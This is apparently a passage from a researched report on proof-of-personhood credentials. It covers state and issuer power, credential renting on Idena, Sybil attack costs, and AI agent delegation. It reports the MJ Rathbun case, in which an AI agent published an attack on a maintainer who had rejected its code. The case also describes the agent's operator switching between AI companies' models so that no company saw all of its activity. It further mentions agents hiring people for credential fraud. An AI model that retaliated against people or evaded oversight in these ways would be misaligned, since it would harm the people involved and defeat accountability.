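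The site learns only that an issuer it trusts vouches for the visitor, though a national issuer would also reveal the visitor's country. The issuer learns when a PID holder collects tokens but can't recognise a token when someone spends it, even with the site's help. The state learns almost nothing if it stays out of issuing. If it runs the issuer or obtains the issuer's records, it can find out who holds tokens and how often they collect more, but not which sites they visit.

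This protects privacy well but makes a site's rules hard to enforce. The visitor has no lasting pseudonym, so a site can't ban anyone for longer than a session. The limit on tokens is also weak for now, because the issuer counts them against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, and current wallets let the user delete it and get another. Porcelli describes a later version with one pseudonym per person on each site, which would be much closer to a personhood credential. That version needs features that today's wallets lack.

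The design excludes anyone without a PID in a wallet, including residents of non-EU countries, and anyone without a suitable device. It also lets a state cut people off. Once the state revokes someone's PID, the issuer refuses to give them more tokens, and their remaining tokens stop working when the issuer next changes its signing key. If the issuer changed keys monthly, a person could lose access within a month to every site that requires the tokens. Porcelli acknowledges that even the later version leaves the state this power.

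Governments would still have influence over a private issuer, as Spain showed when it stopped World from enrolling people. But closing an issuer affects all its users, while revoking a PID can target a single dissident.

Utah and Estonia have tried to give people more control over state-backed identity, Utah through its State-Endorsed Digital Identity law and Estonia through logs that let citizens see who has looked at their data. The issuer of a personhood credential could not keep such a log without breaking the privacy requirement. British Columbia's Person Credential may be a closer precedent, because Adler and colleagues list it among similar credentials that governments already issue.

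### A few dominant issuers

DiResta also worries about private power. Governments have built administrative procedures and accountability over decades, but people who are unhappy with a private issuer may have only its terms of service, arbitration or the option of leaving. She warns of a "personhood oligopoly", in which a few large issuers control access to economic or civic life. For example, a payment platform might require a credential from one particular issuer, which would make that issuer hard to avoid.

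The market for age checks is already concentrated. Porcelli cites a 2026 study of US states that require them, which found that one provider serves over 60% of the sites that verify their users. Issuers of personhood credentials will also want them used as widely as possible, and World has a direct financial reason to want this because it plans to charge apps.

Large issuers can also be unreliable. DiResta cites Humanity Protocol, a private provider whose founder admitted in leaked audio from 2025 that it had verified only about one million of the roughly nine million "Human IDs" it had issued. Sites that relied on such an issuer would let in millions of unverified accounts.

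Adler and colleagues foresaw several of these dangers, including that an issuer might choose which sites can use its credentials or become less trustworthy over time. They recommend outside audits, open-source software and democratic oversight, and suggest a global consortium modelled on ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. DiResta also wants open standards and several issuers.

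The limit on credentials per person favours concentration among issuers. Every extra issuer a site accepts loosens the limit, so a site that wants a strict one has a reason to accept only the one or two issuers that most of its users already use. A new issuer would then struggle to attract people, even if it served those whom the large issuers had left out.

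## Do the credentials still work when people rent them out or use AI agents?

Even a careful issuer can verify who holds a credential only at enrolment. The proof that Ana's phone later sends to a forum shows that the sender has a secret matching an entry in the registry. The sender could be Ana herself, a stranger who has paid to use her phone, or a program she lets run her account.

Adler and colleagues concede, mostly in footnotes, that people could hand verified accounts to AI. They expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then pass them to AI, if a service lets people use a credential without limits. They also describe someone who gives their only verified dating profile to an AI agent and tells it to deceive the people it meets.

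They answer that limits reduce the scale of fraud even when they can't prevent an individual case. A fraudster with one profile is less likely to succeed than one who runs many at once, and a false post spreads less when no seemingly independent accounts repeat it. This is a good answer for schemes that depend on many accounts, such as fake reviews, but it offers little to someone who loses their savings to one convincing profile.

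A site could forbid users from handing their accounts to AI, but the authors admit that it may struggle to detect when someone does so after signing up. They suggest watching for signs such as an account that is active at all hours. Elsewhere, they say agents may learn to imitate real users' behaviour, which would make such signs less useful.

Limits also don't stop an attacker from paying more people. The authors cite one estimate that the underground market for registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022.

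### Idena's puppeteers

The most detailed record of credential renting comes from Idena, a blockchain designed to give each person one account, one vote and an equal share of its rewards. *Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, covers its history from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena and Berman owns its tokens, so both had reason to play down the failure they report.

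Idena verified its members with puzzles instead of documents or body scans. Every one to three weeks, all members logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed pictures that told a story in one order but not in another. Because everyone had to solve them at once, hardly anyone could keep up two accounts. No bots passed during the study period.

Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20% of an account's earnings. Anyone with the account's private key could withdraw that money, but doing so destroyed the account's verified status. A buyer therefore risked the seller keeping a copy of the key and withdrawing the money after the sale. The buyer would also have to solve the puzzles at every later session.

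These measures discouraged sales, so operators instead paid members to attend the sessions and kept control of the members' keys and rewards. Ohlhaver and colleagues call these operators "puppeteers". Some members never had their keys because the operator had given them altered software that hid the keys. Others had their keys but didn't know what they were for.

One Russian operator told Idena's team about more than 500 people who would do the work for local currency. An Indonesian operator had over 1,400 paid accounts. The median reward per session was about $14, while the authors estimate median hourly wages of $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. A session took less than an hour, so an operator could pay the local rate and keep most of the reward. A video from an Egyptian operator showed children taking part, though it is unclear whether anyone paid them.

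In March 2021 Idena let accounts join pools openly, hoping to make the hidden groups visible. Pools did become visible, but they also became cheaper to run, and the share of accounts outside any pool fell from 62% in June 2021 to 27% in May 2022. By then, 23 entities, less than 0.6% of the separate entities on the network, controlled at least about 40% of accounts and the distribution of about 48% of rewards. The three largest controlled about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

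The evidence that these operators controlled the accounts is strong. Accounts in the same pool made transfers at the same moment or one after another, and sent their money to the operator. What the members understood or agreed to is less clear. Operators with about 14% of all accounts admitted paying people to take part. For the rest, the authors rely partly on the absence of advertising, lawsuits or public complaints. They would expect to see these if members had knowingly hired someone to manage their accounts.

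### Would people rent out a credential that pays nothing?

Idena paid tokens to every verified account, so a puppeteer could profit from an account without using it for anything else. A personhood credential that pays its holder nothing would remove that motive, and most people would have no reason to join a pool.

But an attacker may have other uses for verified accounts, such as fraud, ticket resale or political influence. Bot operators have long paid people to solve CAPTCHAs, which shows that a market can form around a check even when passing it earns nothing directly.

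World ID is a less useful comparison because World also gave its users tokens. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite reports from 2023 that sellers on Chinese websites offered World credentials obtained from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. One alleged price was $30.

Renting out a personhood credential could also be easier than working for an Idena puppeteer. An Idena member had to return every few weeks, while a credential holder has to take part only once if a site checks credentials only at sign-up. Unlinkable pseudonymity also protects the seller. If Ana sells her place on a dating site she never uses, a ban there doesn't affect her accounts at the forum or the marketplace. Adler and colleagues argue that people with only one credential give up more by selling it, but they give up much less if they can sell its use one site at a time.

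The same privacy would make rented accounts harder to find. Researchers uncovered Idena's pools by following payments on a public ledger, and Idena could limit the damage by giving each pool a single vote. In May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts held 61% of accounts but only about 2.4% of votes. If one operator rented a thousand personhood credentials, they would appear on a site as a thousand unrelated pseudonyms. The site could check for accounts that behave alike, but the credentials would not show that one operator controlled them.

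### What 1,000 accounts would take

Suppose an attacker wants 1,000 verified accounts on one site, using only rented credentials. Assume the issuers are honest, each willing person can enrol with every issuer the site accepts, and the site doesn't catch anyone. Under Porcelli's rule for the Clear Human Web, the most accounts one person can supply is the sum of the accounts the site allows through each issuer. The table applies this rule to a site that permits one account per credential, then to one that permits five.

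| Accounts per credential | Issuers accepted | Credentials needed | Fewest people needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 1,000 | 334 |
| 5 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 3 | 200 | 67 |

If a service allows one account per credential and accepts three issuers instead of one, an attacker can rent three credentials from each person and needs to find only a third as many people. The attacker still needs the same number of credentials, so at $30 each the total would be $30,000 either way, although somebody who has already agreed to rent out one credential might accept less for the second and third.

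That is far more than 1,000 email addresses cost. It would probably deter someone who wants to praise a restaurant, but perhaps not a government trying to influence an election. Buterin's rule that each extra identity should cost more than the last wouldn't raise the total, because each person renting out a credential would be opening a first account.

An attacker may not need to rent credentials if an issuer is careless. DiResta gives the example of Humanity Protocol. Many of its unverified IDs may belong to real people, but a site that accepted them could not be sure that each person had only a limited number of IDs.

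### Making people prove themselves again

Adler and colleagues require that credentials expire or that holders be checked repeatedly, for example by showing that they still have the passport they enrolled with. A buyer would then have to keep renting a credential instead of buying it once. If $30 bought only a month's use, the attacker's 1,000 accounts would cost $360,000 a year. Sellers would also have regular chances to back out.

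The added cost applies only if the site requires fresh proof. Otherwise, an account opened with a rented credential keeps working after the credential expires. More frequent checks also burden honest users and don't necessarily stop rentals. Idena's members had to prove their personhood at least every three weeks, and operators paid them to come back.

A face check on the holder's phone would be more convenient. World has considered one but, according to Ohlhaver and colleagues, concedes in its white paper that nobody can be sure the phone is running the right software or sending genuine camera images. Such a check works better against a thief than against an owner who helps the buyer cheat.

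Porcelli describes two cryptographic deterrents that have not been implemented. One reveals a token's owner if they use it more than a set number of times in one context. The other lets a buyer steal the seller's secret during the deal, so sellers risk losing more than they meant to sell. Idena's locked money, by contrast, let the seller cheat the buyer. Neither approach would have much effect on people who, like some of Idena's members, never held their own secrets or knew what those secrets were worth.

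*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) adds a second kind of credential. A trusted authority issues the personhood credential, while people who have dealt with one another issue "verifiable relationship credentials" as evidence of reputation and real-world contact. Zero-knowledge proofs combine the two. The paper also formally defines unlinkability and resistance to Sybil attacks, and gives constructions that meet both definitions. Cryptographers can check a design against these definitions, a precise standard that the 2024 proposal lacked.

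Relationship credentials could make renting less attractive, because a newly rented identity would have no reputation and someone with a good reputation would have more to lose by lending their identity. But someone who paid 500 members could have them vouch for one another. Cryptography can show that the credentials are genuine, but not that the relationships behind them are honest or that the holder is the one using the phone.

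### The MJ Rathbun case

A website cannot distinguish renting a credential from delegating to an AI agent, because in both cases someone or something other than the holder uses the account. Porcelli accepts this in the Clear Human Web, which lets a program act within its owner's quota but cannot distinguish that program from one run by a stranger who has paid the owner. A site that welcomes agents therefore needs more information than whether a person has vouched for them.

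In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library (Willison, 2026). The agent ran on software called OpenClaw and used an account called crabby-rathbun. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the change. The project requires a human to be involved in new code, and he had set the task aside for beginners. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name.

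In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh complained that there was no way to trace the person behind the agent. The operator later came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment. They had given the agent its own accounts and switched between AI companies' models, so no single company could see everything it did. They said they had neither ordered the post nor read it before it went up. They left the agent running for six days afterwards. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without instructions, 20% that the operator had directed the attack, and 5% that a human had pretended to be an AI.

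If GitHub, the code-sharing site where the account was registered, had required a personhood credential, it would have known that an enrolled person was behind the agent. It could have suspended that person and refused any new account they tried to open with the same credential. The operator would also have had to use up one of a limited number of accounts on the experiment, which might have made them supervise it more closely.

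Neither GitHub nor Shambaugh would have learned who the operator was. Shambaugh could not have used the credential to sue the operator, who could have started again on another site under an unrelated pseudonym. The credential also would not have shown whether the agent or its operator wrote the post.

DiResta uses the case to separate two problems. In "Sybil collapse", one person runs so many convincing agents that sites can no longer count people. In "attribution collapse", nobody can tell whether an agent is impersonating someone, acting on their behalf or substituting its own judgment for theirs. Personhood credentials mainly help with the first problem. On an auction site, for example, they could reveal that several supposed bidders belong to one person trying to push a price down. For the second, DiResta wants a chain of responsibility that shows whom an agent is acting for and what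 it may do, and lets that person withdraw the agent's authority.

### Identifying agents

Two other methods provide some of what a personhood credential leaves out.

| Method | What a site learns | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Personhood credential | An enrolled person vouches for the agent | Who that person is and what they authorised |
| Authenticated delegation | Which user authorised the agent, and within what limits | Whether the same person has other accounts |
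| Signed requests | Which operator's software is visiting | Whether it is acting for a particular user |

In 2025, Tobin South, a coauthor of the 2024 proposal, and colleagues argued for authenticated delegation, which builds on the standards that let people sign in to one service with an account from another. Ana could authorise an assistant to buy a concert ticket for up to $100, and the seller could check both her permission and the limit. This makes it clearer who is accountable than a personhood credential does, but Ana is no longer anonymous to the service. Adler and colleagues expected that some sites would need to know exactly whom an agent represents, and said a fuller system would probably be necessary.

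Signed requests suit search crawlers and other openly automated visitors. The operator publishes a public key, the program signs each request with the matching private key, and the site checks the signature. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, chartered a working group on this called Web Bot Auth in October 2025, and the group revised its draft protocol a year later. The charter leaves the program's end user out of scope, so the standard would not show whom an assistant works for.

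Singal reported that World launched tools in 2026 for AI agents as well as banks. A World ID linked to an agent can show a shop that the agent's owner enrolled with World, but it can't show by itself whether the owner approved a particular purchase.

All of these methods work only if sites require them. The person who ran MJ Rathbun made an effort to stay hidden and would have been unlikely to present a credential voluntarily.

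### Could AI forge a credential?

The 2024 proposal assumes that AI can neither pass for a person offline nor break modern cryptography. The first assumption is weaker than it sounds, because an agent can pay someone to visit a licensing office for it. Porcelli cites a 2026 study by Pulak Mehta of a marketplace where AI agents offer people paid tasks. The tasks included credential fraud and getting around authentication checks, for a median of $25. The credential limit still applies to each person hired, so the agent would have to hire a new person for every credential from the same issuer.

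Determined attackers may also manage to fool or compromise an Orb, World's scanner, according to the World white paper that Ohlhaver and colleagues quote. An attacker who controlled an Orb might be able to create credentials that belong to no real person.

The assumption about cryptography depends on current knowledge. Adler and colleagues point out that neither people nor AI systems know an efficient way to solve certain mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers. An AI system could discover one, but most advances in mathematics would not threaten the credentials. Faster multiplication, for example, would speed up an attacker's calculations slightly without making factoring easy. The danger would come from a practical attack on the particular problem that a scheme relies on.

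The damage would depend on which part of the cryptography failed. An attacker who could recover Ana's secret s from H(s) could use her credential and work out her pseudonym on every site. If the attacker could only fake the zero-knowledge proofs, they could open unlimited accounts but would not learn which existing accounts were Ana's.

Porcelli's tokens carry RSA signatures, so anyone who could factor an issuer's key could forge unlimited tokens. Porcelli still relied on RSA in a revision dated 31 October 2026 and reported no such attack, though this is only weak evidence that RSA will stay safe. If such an attack appeared, issuers could switch to a different signature method and issue new credentials. Sites would then have to ask every user for a new proof, because they could not otherwise tell which existing accounts relied on forged tokens.
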